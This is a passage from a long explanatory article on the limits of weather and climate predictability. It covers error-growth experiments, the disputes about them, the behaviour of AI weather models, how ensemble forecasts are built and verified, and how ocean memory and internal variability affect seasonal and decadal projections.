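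Selz and Craig also describe how the errors spread. In regions of thunderstorms and heavy rain, tiny errors scramble the forecast pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Gravity waves (ripples in the air's density layers) and air flowing out of the cloud tops then carry the errors outwards. As the wider winds adjust, the errors begin to grow on the scale of low-pressure systems and finally of the whole planet. In today's forecasts, errors skip the early steps because the starting errors in the large-scale pattern are already big enough to grow directly.

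### The dispute over the 2019 estimate

Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh criticised the design of the ECMWF experiment in a published comment. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) answered them in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, which also sets out the objections.

The critics doubted that ten members with these starting differences represented real forecast errors. ECMWF's ensemble adds patterns chosen to grow fast and random terms that imitate model error. Sun and colleagues replied that such additions would have made it impossible to tell how much of the growth came from small scales. They also compared their runs with ECMWF's 50-member operational ensemble for the same summer dates. Errors in the operational ensemble grew faster than in their runs for about two days and at nearly the same rate afterwards. Its first ten members gave almost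 the same result as all 50. This answers the objection fairly well for a limit near ten days.

Žagar and Szunyogh's point about the tropics is stronger. Starting errors are largest there and at large scales, so dividing every error by ten reduces those errors most in absolute terms. The extra days of predictability in the mid-latitudes might therefore come from better knowledge of the tropics. Sun and colleagues called this speculative and cited earlier work in which tiny errors grew in much the same way whether they began at large or small scales. They lacked the computing time to repeat the experiment and offered no run that reduced errors in only one region.

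The critics preferred to estimate the gains with a simple growth equation, fitted separately to each size of weather pattern. Sun and colleagues showed that this equation is mathematically the same as their own. But the critics had fitted theirs to real forecasts, so its extra term includes model error as well as errors from small scales. Sun and colleagues also objected to treating each size separately, because if forecasters removed the error at only one size, errors from neighbouring sizes would quickly spread to it.

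In their reply, Sun and colleagues clarified that the gain of up to five days requires both a nearly perfect model and a starting error one-tenth as large, so better observations alone will not be enough. They also allowed that the estimate could change once global models have grids finer than about 1 km and fully resolve thunderstorms. Zhang and colleagues had expected errors to grow faster in finer models, which would make the real limit shorter than their estimate.

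All these experiments measure how quickly nearly identical runs of the same model diverge. They are good evidence about the atmosphere only if errors grow in the model as they do in reality, which is least certain for thunderstorms, where the fastest growth begins. Models with different equations and grids agree, which is reassuring, but their agreement would not reveal a weakness they all share.

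### Forecasts fitted to weather that had already happened

Vonich and Hakim approached the question from the other end. Instead of timing how fast two runs diverge, they looked for a starting state from which a forecast stays close to the real weather. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, on a grid of one degree, or about 110 km at the equator. In a neural network, a computer can calculate how a small change in each input number would alter the forecast error days later, which allows it to improve the starting state step by step:

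x(new) = x(old) − η · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the starting state, L is the forecast's error relative to the ERA5 reanalysis, and η is the step size. The researchers began with the ERA5 state and a two-day forecast, adjusted the state many times, then lengthened the forecast by three days and repeated the process.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, with forecasts of up to 14 days. On day ten, the average squared error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and the reduction was never less than 77%. For 61 of the starting dates, they repeated the search with more precise arithmetic and extended it to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed above the 60% correlation for 27.5 days, and their correlation with the real weather was still statistically significant on day 33.

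Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search used the weather that followed. In the 61 long cases, the computer was fitting nearly all of the 33 days. In the 14-day searches, errors after the fitted period grew about as fast as in an ordinary forecast, and the advantage disappeared near day 30. A forecast that is still close to the real weather on day 14 behaves from then on much like one started that day.

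Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist. But they would not expect any starting state to give a useful forecast for a month if small-scale errors made large-scale weather unpredictable after two weeks. They suggest that rapid error growth at small scales may have only a weak effect on large scales.

Another possible explanation is that the search compensates for events that no forecaster could foresee on day zero. If thunderstorms on day five push a low-pressure system off course by day 15, the reanalysis includes the displaced system, and the search can use it to alter the starting state until GraphCast reaches the same pattern by a different route. The search can adjust roughly ten million numbers. Vonich and Hakim reply that the reanalysis path it has to match contains about 64 times as many, that ten times more adjustment steps brought no appreciable improvement, and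 that the average change to the starting state is physically sensible. This change strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average change to every starting state lowered the error by only 1–2%, so almost all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each date.

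If the altered states are closer to the truth, they should help other models too. Vonich and Hakim fed all 732 into Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. On day four, when Pangu-Weather improved most, its error fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather was at a disadvantage because it uses only one of the two moments that GraphCast starts from and omits some of the adjusted variables. Still, much of GraphCast's improvement probably came from correcting the model's own errors. The result was less hopeful than that of their earlier study of a single heatwave, in which the two models improved about equally.

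The transfer test used starting states fitted over 14 days, so no second model has confirmed skill beyond two weeks. The experiment shows that a fairly coarse AI model can follow the real large-scale weather for about a month when researchers choose its starting state knowing how the weather later developed, but it does not show whether even an exact measurement of the atmosphere would lead to that state.

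### How AI models treat tiny errors

A month-long match is less surprising if tiny errors grow slowly in the model. In 2023 Selz and Craig ran Pangu-Weather from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the present uncertainty, and found none of the rapid early error growth that physical models produce. For the 2026 study they tested six AI models in the same way, running each five times from 26 June 2021, a day of strong thunderstorms over North America. They compared these with ICON, a physical model, on a 2.5 km grid, in which the error energy grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours.

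In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, errors grew slowly from the beginning, and every further reduction of the starting error extended the forecast, as if the atmosphere had no intrinsic limit. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed faster early growth, and the forecast horizon levelled off at about 15 to 17 days, most clearly in GraphCast and NeuralGCM. The cause was numerical noise, because rounding errors were larger than the differences being tested. The errors appeared almost everywhere instead of where it was raining, and in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM they vanished when Selz and Craig replaced the graphics processor, which calculates with fewer digits, with an ordinary one. Neither the apparent limit in these models nor its absence in the others is therefore evidence about the atmosphere.

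Vonich and Hakim's check on GraphCast could hardly have revealed the missing small-scale error growth, because their twin runs started with differences of about a quarter of today's starting error. Selz and Craig's earlier work suggests that small-scale growth takes over only below about a tenth of that error. For the same reason, the defect seems to do little harm in everyday forecasting, where starting errors are much larger and grow at a realistic rate in AI models.

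AI models designed to produce ensembles have not clearly solved the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with the ECMWF ensemble in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*. At scales of 4,000 km and more, the spread grew realistically in all four. At about 400 km, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the ECMWF spread and remained below it, though the model's grid is so coarse that 400 km is near the smallest scale it can represent. The other three began close to saturation at that scale, so the test provides little evidence about whether they can reproduce fast growth.

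### Coarse training data

Selz and Craig suspect that the training data are the cause. AI weather models learn from analyses and reanalyses, whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the tiny differences in the test, so the models have no examples from which to learn how two almost identical atmospheres diverge. They add that training a model to minimise its average error encourages similar forecasts from similar starting states.

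In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the lack of rapid error growth to coarse-graining, the removal of small and fast processes from the training data. They tested this with another Lorenz system, in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, by training networks of identical design on different parts of its output. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but lacked the rapid error growth. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The training data came directly from the equations, so errors in an analysis cannot explain the result. All the networks also minimised the same squared error, which is evidence against the training goal being the main cause.

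Hassanzadeh and colleagues then trained AI models to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase small details, and recreating them in a reversed calculation makes tiny errors grow rapidly. Yet a network trained on ERA5 produced useful backward forecasts for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days forwards. The rules it learned must therefore be smoother and closer to reversible than the atmosphere. The researchers attribute this to AI models learning the average effect of small processes on large ones without simulating the small processes, which avoids the errors that simulating them would cause.

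Pangu-Weather allowed a check on a full weather model because its developers trained separate versions for time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. From the 24-hour version to the one-hour version, the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, and error growth became much faster and came to depend on the size of the starting error, as in ICON. In the one-hour version, errors saturated at small scales first and then spread to larger ones.

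Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour version has the real butterfly effect. Its errors do not always grow fastest at first where it rains, and at the smallest scales its runs differ by more than is physically possible. The one-hour version may also lose skill simply because it takes 24 steps to simulate each day, and every step adds an error. The experiment with the Lorenz system gives clearer evidence for coarse-graining, but only for a system with 264 variables.

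If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, AI models forecast large-scale weather well partly because they leave out the process that may limit how far ahead it can be forecast. The slow growth of errors in these models would then not show that the real atmosphere has no such limit. It would also remain unclear how strongly real small-scale errors affect large weather systems. Researchers have so far estimated this effect only with physical models that simulate thunderstorms imperfectly. Vonich and Hakim suggest running their altered starting states in a physical model. If the forecasts stayed accurate well past two weeks in a physical model that resolves thunderstorms, that would cast serious doubt on the estimates from twin experiments. A failure would be harder to interpret, because states fitted to GraphCast's errors might not suit any other model.

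## How ensembles turn diverging runs into probabilities

A single forecast gives no indication of how wrong it may be. Weather services therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and use the differences between them to estimate the uncertainty. ECMWF and its American counterpart have done this routinely since 1992. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the present state of the atmosphere from observations, and estimate how large the errors in that state probably are.
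2. Draw a set of alternative starting states that differ from the estimate by plausible errors.
3. Run the model forward from each one, with small random changes to its parameterisations.
4. Count the members in which the event occurs and divide by the number of members.

If 15 of 50 members show heavy rain in a town on Thursday, the forecast probability is 30%. This is a good probability only if the members scatter the way real outcomes would, which depends on steps 2 and 3.

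According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the centre runs 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed member twice a day, out to 15 days. A second ensemble, with 100 perturbed members on a coarser grid, runs once a day and extends to day 46.

### Choosing the starting states

The state of ECMWF's model consists of about a billion numbers, so 50 members can sample very few of the possible errors. It matters which ones, because errors of the same size can grow very differently. Take an invented system of two variables, in which starting errors a and b become a + 2b and b after two days:

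| Starting error (a, b) | Error after two days | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| (0.38, 0.92) | (2.22, 0.92) | 2.41 |
| (0.92, −0.38) | (0.16, −0.38) | 0.41 |

The starting error in the third row, which mathematicians call the leading singular vector, grows more than any other. ECMWF calculates the 50 patterns whose energy grows most over 48 hours in each hemisphere outside the tropics, and five for each of up to six tropical areas. Each ensemble member receives a different random mixture of these patterns. If the perturbations were purely random, members might stay close together because the weather was predictable or because the perturbations had missed the growing errors, and forecasters could not tell which. ECMWF cites a case in which singular vectors captured a major change to a blocked flow and random perturbations did not.

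Singular vectors represent errors that will grow, but not necessarily the errors in the starting estimate. To represent those, ECMWF uses an ensemble of data assimilations. Data assimilation corrects a short earlier forecast towards new observations, as in a reanalysis. The centre repeats it 50 times, each time adding random errors to the observations, as large as the errors it expects them to contain already. The spread of the 50 results then roughly matches the uncertainty that remains in the starting estimate after the observations are used.

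In principle these 50 states should be enough, but the ensemble was not reliable when ECMWF tried them alone. The centre therefore also adds the singular vectors, and adjusts their size as the rest of the system changes. After refining the data assimilations in November 2024, it made the singular-vector perturbations 15% smaller (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*).

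### Why forecasters add noise to the model

A parameterisation usually gives the average effect of clouds under given conditions. But the same temperature and humidity in a grid box can occur with one large thunderstorm or several small ones. If every ensemble member uses the average, they all make the same error and their results stay too similar. ECMWF has added random variations to its model since 1998. Leutbecher (2017) reports that these variations made the ensemble more reliable and reduced the error of its mean.

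The present scheme, in use since November 2024, varies 27 elements of the formulas for convection, clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes. Each element has its own random pattern, which combines variations about 1,000 km wide lasting around three days with variations about 3,000 km wide lasting around 30 days. Unlike its predecessor, the scheme conserves moisture and energy locally, and it represents uncertainty near the ground better.

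The noise has to persist because independent noise largely cancels out. After 100 steps, independent random pushes typically add up to ten times a single push, while pushes that keep the same sign and size add up to 100 times. A common formula for persistent noise is

e(t) = ρ e(t−1) + σ√(1 − ρ²) z(t)

where z is a fresh random number at each step, σ sets the size of the noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how long it lasts.

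Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, tested such noise in the Lorenz system with eight slow and 256 fast variables. They replaced the fast variables with formulas fitted to their effect on the slow ones. Persistent noise made the spread grow faster early in the forecast and match the error better, but did not increase the system's long-run variability. Varying the formulas' coefficients could not replace the noise, because the true effect of the fast variables still scatters around the fitted curve even when there is enough data to make the coefficients almost certain.

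Noise can also be too strong. After the 2024 upgrade, some of ECMWF's ensemble members produced rather extreme weather, and Haiden and colleagues expected the centre to reduce the spread again somewhat.

### How many members are enough

Even a perfect ensemble gives only an estimate of a probability, because it has a limited number of members. If the true probability is p and the N members are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

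√(p(1 − p)/N)

If an event's true probability is 10% and the ensemble has 50 members, the standard error of the estimated probability is √(0.1 × 0.9/50) = 0.042, or about 4 percentage points. The event occurs in five members on average, but in about a quarter of such forecasts it occurs in at most two members or at least eight.

| Members | Standard error for a 10% event | Chance that no member shows a 1% event |
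|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 90% |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | less than 0.01% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many members. A 50-member ensemble is adequate for estimating the chance of an ordinary rainy day but poor for estimating the chance of a once-in-a-century flood. If the model or the perturbations are wrong, adding members makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

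### Testing an ensemble

One day's weather can't show whether a forecast probability of 30% was correct, so forecasters have to test many forecasts together. If an ensemble is reliable, the real weather behaves statistically like one more member. Averaged over many forecasts, the error of the ensemble mean should then match the spread, which is the members' typical distance from that mean, apart from a small correction for the number of members.

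For the winter of 2024–25, Haiden and colleagues found a very good match between the spread of ECMWF's ensemble and its forecast error for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level over the Northern Hemisphere. For temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, the spread was too small, and the shortfall had grown since earlier years.

An ensemble's spread should rise and fall with its typical error, as well as match it on average. An ensemble whose spread is always 2 °C passes the test of matching on average even if its typical error is 1 °C on half the days and 2.6 °C on the other half. Forecasters therefore group forecasts by spread and compare each group's spread with its actual error. In ECMWF's ensemble, the spread is only a moderate guide to the error on day one, but by day six it captures most of the variation between places and dates. This suggests that forecasters can use an ensemble to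 identify in advance which forecasts deserve more trust.

A rank histogram shows where actual outcomes fall among the ensemble members, ordered from lowest to highest. Three members create four slots: below all the members, between the lower two, between the upper two, and above them all. If the members forecast 2, 4 and 6 °C for a town and the actual temperature is 5 °C, the outcome falls in the third slot. Over many forecasts, a quarter of the outcomes should fall in each slot if the ensemble is reliable. With 50 members there are 51 slots, and only about 4% of outcomes should fall outside the whole ensemble. If the spread is too small, too many outcomes fall in the outermost slots and the histogram is U-shaped. If the spread is too large, the histogram has a hump in the middle, and if the model is always too cold or too warm, the histogram slopes.

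To draw a reliability diagram, forecasters group their forecasts by the probability they gave and plot how often the event occurred in each group. If they gave a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rained on 62, the shortfall of eight days is less than two standard errors and could easily be chance. If it rained on 620 of 1,000 such days, the shortfall would be more than five standard errors, provided the days were independent. A forecaster who always gives the usual frequency of rain for the time of year is also reliable but provides no new information. A good ensemble therefore also has to be sharp, which means having the smallest spread that remains reliable.

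The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards both properties. It compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F(x), the probability of a value no higher than x, with a step from 0 to 1 at the actual value y:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x − y)]² dx

where H is 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise. For an ensemble, this equals the members' average distance from the actual value minus half the average distance between two members, counting every ordered pair and each member paired with itself. For 2, 4 and 6 °C and an outcome of 5 °C, the first average is 5/3 and the second is 16/9, so the score is 0.78 °C. Lower is better. Here are some other forecasts with the same mean:

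| Forecast | CRPS if the temperature is 5 °C |
|---|---|
| 4 °C (a single run) | 1.00 °C |
| 3.8, 4 and 4.2 °C | 0.91 °C |
| 2, 4 and 6 °C | 0.78 °C |
| −2, 4 and 10 °C | 1.67 °C |

The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters cannot improve their expected score over many days by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe. A badly chosen spread may still score well by luck on a particular day.

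Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, used the CRPS to measure how long ECMWF's ensemble beat the usual odds for the time of year. It did so for 16 to 23 days for the weather at single grid points at a given moment, and for considerably longer for averages over larger areas and longer periods. Beating the usual odds is a weaker requirement than the 60% correlation behind the ten-day figure for useful forecasts. It also depends on having an ensemble, whose distribution can still contain a slight shift in the odds near the limit of predictability. The average squared error of a single run rises there to twice the natural variance, so forecasting the average for the time of year would do better.

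### Too little spread and too weak a signal

Too little spread is the more familiar failure. If the spread is half the typical error and the errors follow a normal curve, 41% of outcomes fall outside the ensemble's 5–95% range instead of the expected 10%. The usual causes are starting perturbations that are too small and model errors that all members share. Forecasters can correct much of the shortfall afterwards by widening the distribution to fit past errors, but this doesn't add information that the ensemble lacks.

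Seasonal forecasters have met the opposite problem, chiefly in predicting the North Atlantic Oscillation. This variation in the pressure difference between Iceland and the Azores makes northern European winters mild or cold. In several forecasting systems, the ensemble mean followed the real winters more closely than the model's own members. Meteorologists call this the signal-to-noise paradox, because the ensemble mean should predict the model's own members better than it predicts the real world.

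As an invented example, suppose the predictable signal accounts for 9% of the variance between winters in the model but 36% in reality, and rises and falls in the same winters in both. A single member then has a correlation of 0.18 with the real winters but only 0.09 with another member. The mean of 50 members has a correlation of 0.55 with the real winters and 0.27 with another member. The model's signal has the right timing but is too weak, so the members scatter too much around their mean and the forecast probabilities stay too close to the usual odds. Forecasters can average many members to isolate the signal, then amplify it by a factor they must estimate from past winters.

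Researchers disagree about the cause. Models may respond too weakly to the slow influences that make a winter predictable, such as tropical sea temperatures and winds in the stratosphere. Simulated storms may do too little to reinforce a displaced jet stream, or simulated weather patterns may break up too soon. Chance may also explain part of the paradox. A correlation of 0.6 over 20 winters has a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.8, which includes the 0.3 that a very large ensemble would imply in this example. Several models show the same paradox, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because researchers test them against many of the same winters.

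### What AI ensembles achieve

ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, became operational on 1 July 2025 with 51 members on a grid of about 31 km. Training a network to minimise squared error pushes its forecasts towards the average outcome, which makes them too smooth and too alike. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that ECMWF instead trained the network on a form of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). During training, the network produces two members from different random noise, and the score favours members that are close to the actual weather but different from each other. The trained network can generate as many members as a forecaster wants.

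Lang and Magnusson report improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble for conditions well above the ground. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that ECMWF's AI models typically reduce error by 5–15% in the medium range. For precipitation the reduction is about 10%, which makes an AI forecast as good as a physics-based one issued half a day to a day later. In *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, Haiden (2026) shows that the CRPS falls by up to 15% for temperature two metres above the ground and up to 10% for temperature at 850 hPa.

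AI forecasts do less well on extremes. They place tropical cyclones more accurately but make them too weak. When Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps in April 2025, both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the rain. AIFS ENS underestimated it more, probably in part because its grid is coarser.

The first version of AIFS ENS also had too much spread in many variables above the ground. For temperature at 850 hPa, ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports too much spread from day two to day eight. The AI ensemble has smaller errors than the physics-based one but uses the same starting perturbations, including the singular vectors added to increase the physics-based ensemble's spread. For temperature near the ground, Haiden found that the AI ensemble's spread matched its error more closely than the physics-based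 ensemble's did.

The network also depends on the physical system for its starting states. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20% when ECMWF tested the first version with starting states from an upgraded physical system. ECMWF retrained the network on samples of the new data and introduced the second version on 12 May 2026, together with the upgrade.

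The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs a 31-member AI ensemble that uses about 9% of the computing its physics-based ensemble needs. In October, NOAA (2025) said the two performed comparably. Carrier Management (2026) reports early results in which the AI ensemble extends forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. NOAA also combines the two into a 62-member hybrid, which outperforms either alone across all major atmospheric variables. Combining two models with different errors can represent uncertainty that neither covers alone, and doubling the number of members halves the sampling variance.

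These scores are mostly calculated separately for each variable and place, so they could miss a member whose winds are plausible at every point but do not fit together. In *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues examined a year of forecasts from GenCast, Google DeepMind's AI ensemble. At large scales the spread grew realistically. Below about 400 km, the energy of the wind gradually increased during the forecast, whereas in physical models it dissipates. The rotating and diverging parts of the wind also became equally strong, as they are in random noise. The researchers found the same pattern in AIFS ENS and suspect that it comes from the noise used to generate the members.

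Chen and colleagues found a similar build-up of small-scale energy in GenCast and AIFS ENS, which both use noise that is independent at each point. FourCastNet 3, whose noise has a spatial pattern, avoided the steady build-up but still did not transfer energy between scales realistically. This comparison covered only one starting date, so Kim and Yoon's year of forecasts is stronger evidence. The defect is separate from AI models' failure to reproduce fast error growth, though both concern the same small scales. The defect probably matters little for the chance of frost in one town, but more for anything that depends on sharp contrasts in the wind, such as the edge of the jet stream.

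### Why the tests do not reach 2100

After ten years, a centre that issues ten-day forecasts twice a day can check about 7,300 of them for each place and variable. When ECMWF changes its model, it runs the new version for dates spread over the past 20 years and uses the results to calibrate the forecasts, so it does not have to wait for new ones to accumulate. Weather is similar on neighbouring days, so there are fewer independent tests than forecasts, but still enough to show when the ensemble's spread is wrong.

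Global temperature records begin in 1850, so they contain fewer than six separate 30-year periods for testing projected probabilities of climate averages. Even with six tests, the standard error on a 70% probability is 19 percentage points, too large to distinguish it from 50%. These periods are also poor tests because modellers already knew how much the world had warmed and because forcing was weaker than in many scenarios for 2100. Researchers can still check parts of a projection, such as a region's year-to-year variability or the first decades of an old projection, against observations.

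Scientists will have only one outcome to check end-of-century projections against. It is more than 70 years away, and emissions may not follow any of the scenarios. Even if emissions closely match one scenario and warming falls outside the projected 5–95% range, that would not prove the ensemble unreliable, because a perfectly reliable ensemble would miss this way one time in ten.

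## What the starting state still affects after years and decades

A forecaster in December may be able to say whether the coming monsoon is more likely to be wet or dry, but no one can say then whether it will rain in Mumbai on 10 July. Some information in the starting state remains useful beyond the range of weather forecasts because parts of the climate system, above all the ocean, change slowly. Warming the top two and a half metres of the sea by one degree takes about as much heat as warming all the air above them by the same amount, so a layer of unusually warm water 100 m deep can warm the air for months and change how often storms form and how much rain they bring.

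Climate scientists call this persistence "memory". In an invented example, a patch of sea is 2 °C warmer than normal, and on average 90% of any departure from normal survives from one month to the next. The best forecast is then 1.1 °C above normal after six months, 0.6 °C after a year and 0.2 °C after two. Random weather keeps adding new departures, so the starting temperature accounts for 28% of the variance in temperature after six months, but only 8% after a year. This kind of memory fades gradually, so the forecast does not become useless on any particular date.

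### El Niño and the monsoon

The best-known source of seasonal predictability is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. The trade winds normally hold warm water in the west. When they weaken, the warm water spreads east, which weakens the winds further. La Niña is the opposite, cool phase. Both change rainfall far beyond the Pacific. They develop over months, so forecasters can often predict them.

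How far ahead forecasts can reach seems to depend on whether they start from El Niño or La Niña. *Why is Seasonal Climate Predictable Beyond the Limit of Deterministic Predictability* (García-Morales, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used records of the depth of the tropical oceans' warm upper layer from 1871 to 2010 to measure how widely conditions scattered in the months after strong El Niño and La Niña events. After El Niño peaks, the scatter levelled off quickly, which limits prediction to about ten months. After La Niña it grew more slowly, and the paper puts the potential limit at about 30 months. Physical models may not reach that limit, partly because conditions vary so much from one spring to the next that forecasts through spring tend to fail.

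Their more striking result is a correlation of 0.84 between an index of the tropical oceans in December and India's June to September monsoon rainfall, which began 18 months later. Taken at face value, the index would account for 71% of the variance in monsoon rain, an unusually large share for a seasonal forecast.

The figure should be discounted heavily, though, because the researchers built and tested the index on the same 136 years of data. They mapped where December conditions correlated with later rainfall, kept the regions where the correlation was statistically significant, and added them up, weighting each by its correlation. Some regions will have passed the significance test by chance, and their chance agreement with rainfall in those years counts as skill. A fair test would choose the regions from one set of years and score the index on another. García-Morales and colleagues cite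 a separate study in which a neural network, trained on climate simulations and then on observations, turned some of this potential into forecasts.

They also argue that errors in monsoon forecasts are smallest 19 months ahead, which would fit the 18-month correlation. But for rainfall, they measured how much it varies between years in each calendar month. Nineteen months after July is February, when India gets so little rain that the amount can hardly vary. The minimum would be there even if the monsoon were completely unpredictable.

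They explain the long lead by proposing that the ocean and the monsoon influence each other and settle into similar patterns with a delay. In a mathematical model of two coupled chaotic systems, one followed the other 18 months later with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.2 at the same moment. This shows that chaos does not rule out such a link. But they chose the coupling strength themselves, and the correlation fell when the coupling was weaker, so the model is not evidence that the real link is this strong.

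### Many histories from one model

*Projecting North American Climate over the Next 50 Years*, by Deser, Phillips and colleagues, cites studies showing that slow patterns in the North Pacific and North Atlantic can last for decades, but that forecasters can predict them less than about ten years ahead. Beyond that, climate modellers can only measure how much the possible sequences of warm and cold years differ. They do this with a large ensemble, running one model tens of times over the same decades under the same scenario.

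The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) has produced several sets of climate model runs that differ only in their starting state. *Forced and Internal Components of Winter Air Temperature Trends over North America*, by Deser, Terray and Phillips, analyses a set of 30 runs that begin in 1920. Their air temperatures differ at first by about 10⁻¹⁴ of a degree, roughly the size of the computer's rounding errors. That difference must double about 47 times to reach one degree. Even if each doubling took two days, the runs would have unrelated weather after about three months.

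The ensemble allows a simple separation:

trend in one run = forced response + internal variability

All the runs have the same forcing, so averaging their trends gives the forced response. Subtracting that average from one run's trend leaves the part due to internal variability. Deser and Phillips's earlier study did this with 40 runs of an older NCAR model. The runs started from the same ocean state but from the weather of different days around 1 January 2000. The table gives changes over 2010–60, averaged over the United States without Alaska and Hawaii.

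| Run | Forced response | Internal variability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, least warming | 2.1 °C | −1.3 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Winter, most warming | 2.1 °C | +1.3 °C | 3.4 °C |
| Summer, weak warming | 2.1 °C | −1.0 °C | 1.1 °C |
| Summer, strong warming | 2.1 °C | +1.2 °C | 3.3 °C |
| Summer rain, a drying run | 0.13 mm/day | −0.31 mm/day | −0.18 mm/day |
| Summer rain, a wetter run | 0.13 mm/day | +0.31 mm/day | 0.44 mm/day |

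The runs differ more over smaller regions. The forced winter warming is 1–2 °C over most of this area and 5–6 °C near the Arctic Ocean. But parts of the United States cool in some runs, and much of Canada warms by more than 5 °C in others. In Seattle, winters warm by 3 °C over 50 years in one run and cool slightly in another.

It may seem odd that weather with a memory of a few weeks can produce a trend lasting 50 years. No memory is needed. If winters vary independently with a standard deviation s, a straight line fitted through n of them will show a chance change with a standard deviation of about

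s × √(12/n)

Over 50 winters, chance alone typically produces a temperature change of 0.49s in either direction, or about 0.6 °C if s is 1.25 °C. A few more cold winters near the end than near the beginning are enough to produce a cooling of this size.

In the NCAR runs, most of these chance trends come from the winds. One pattern of air pressure, centred over the North Pacific, accounts for 59% of the variance between runs in winter pressure trends. Western Canada gets more air from the north in runs where pressure over the North Pacific rises, and more mild ocean air in runs where it falls. A strong trend in this pattern makes the difference between less than 1 °C and 3–4 °C of warming in the Pacific Northwest.

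The signal-to-noise ratio is the forced response divided by the standard deviation of the chance trends. If the trends follow a normal curve, 98% of runs change in the same direction as the forced response at a ratio of 2, 84% at a ratio of 1, and 69% at a ratio of 0.5. For rainfall, the ratio is generally below 1 over the United States in both seasons and mostly below 2 over Canada and Alaska. Deser and colleagues found roughly equal odds of wetter or drier summers over much of the continent, even after 50 years of rising greenhouse gases.

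The ratio is higher for temperature, and more than 95% of runs warm over 50 years at almost every location. Over 25 years, the chance of winter warming is only 55–75% in parts of the continent's northwest and southeast.

These odds depend on the model having realistic variability. In the middle of the continent in winter, the signal-to-noise ratio for temperature is 1–2 in the NCAR model but 3–4 in a German model that Deser and colleagues analyzed in the same way. In both models, rainfall is much less certain than temperature.

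### Changing the weather or changing the ocean

A perturbation of 10⁻¹⁴ of a degree changes the weather but leaves every run with almost the same ocean at first. An ensemble made this way covers the futures that could follow from one ocean state. If that state is not known exactly or is unusual, the ensemble's range may be too narrow or off-centre for the first decades.

Hawkins, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Irreducible uncertainty in near-term climate projections*, tested how much this matters with a fast, coarse climate model in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. They made three ensembles that each started from a single ocean state, with a change of about a thousandth of a degree at one point of the sea surface, and a fourth whose 30 runs all had different ocean states. These are the trends in European winter temperature, with the standard deviation between runs:

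| Starting ocean | First 20 years, °C per decade | First 50 years, °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| State A, 100 runs | −0.17 ± 0.43 | 0.39 ± 0.12 |
| State B, 50 runs | 1.41 ± 0.45 | 0.37 ± 0.14 |
| State C, 50 runs | −0.12 ± 0.35 | 0.27 ± 0.10 |
| 30 different states | 0.41 ± 0.56 | 0.41 ± 0.15 |

Someone who had only the runs from state A would expect Europe to cool slightly over 20 years, but none of the runs from state B show Europe cooling. After 50 years the ensembles give nearly the same result. The ocean's starting state hardly affects global temperature around the time carbon dioxide has doubled, when every run has warmed by between 2.25 and 2.64 °C.

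The European differences come largely from the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), which carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold, dense water south at depth. In state A, the AMOC strengthened for a few years and then declined in nearly all the runs, and European temperatures followed the same pattern. Hawkins and colleagues warn that their model varies more than the real climate. The year-to-year standard deviation of its global temperature is 0.18 °C, compared with a rough estimate of 0.12 °C from observations. The real effect of the ocean state is therefore probably smaller.

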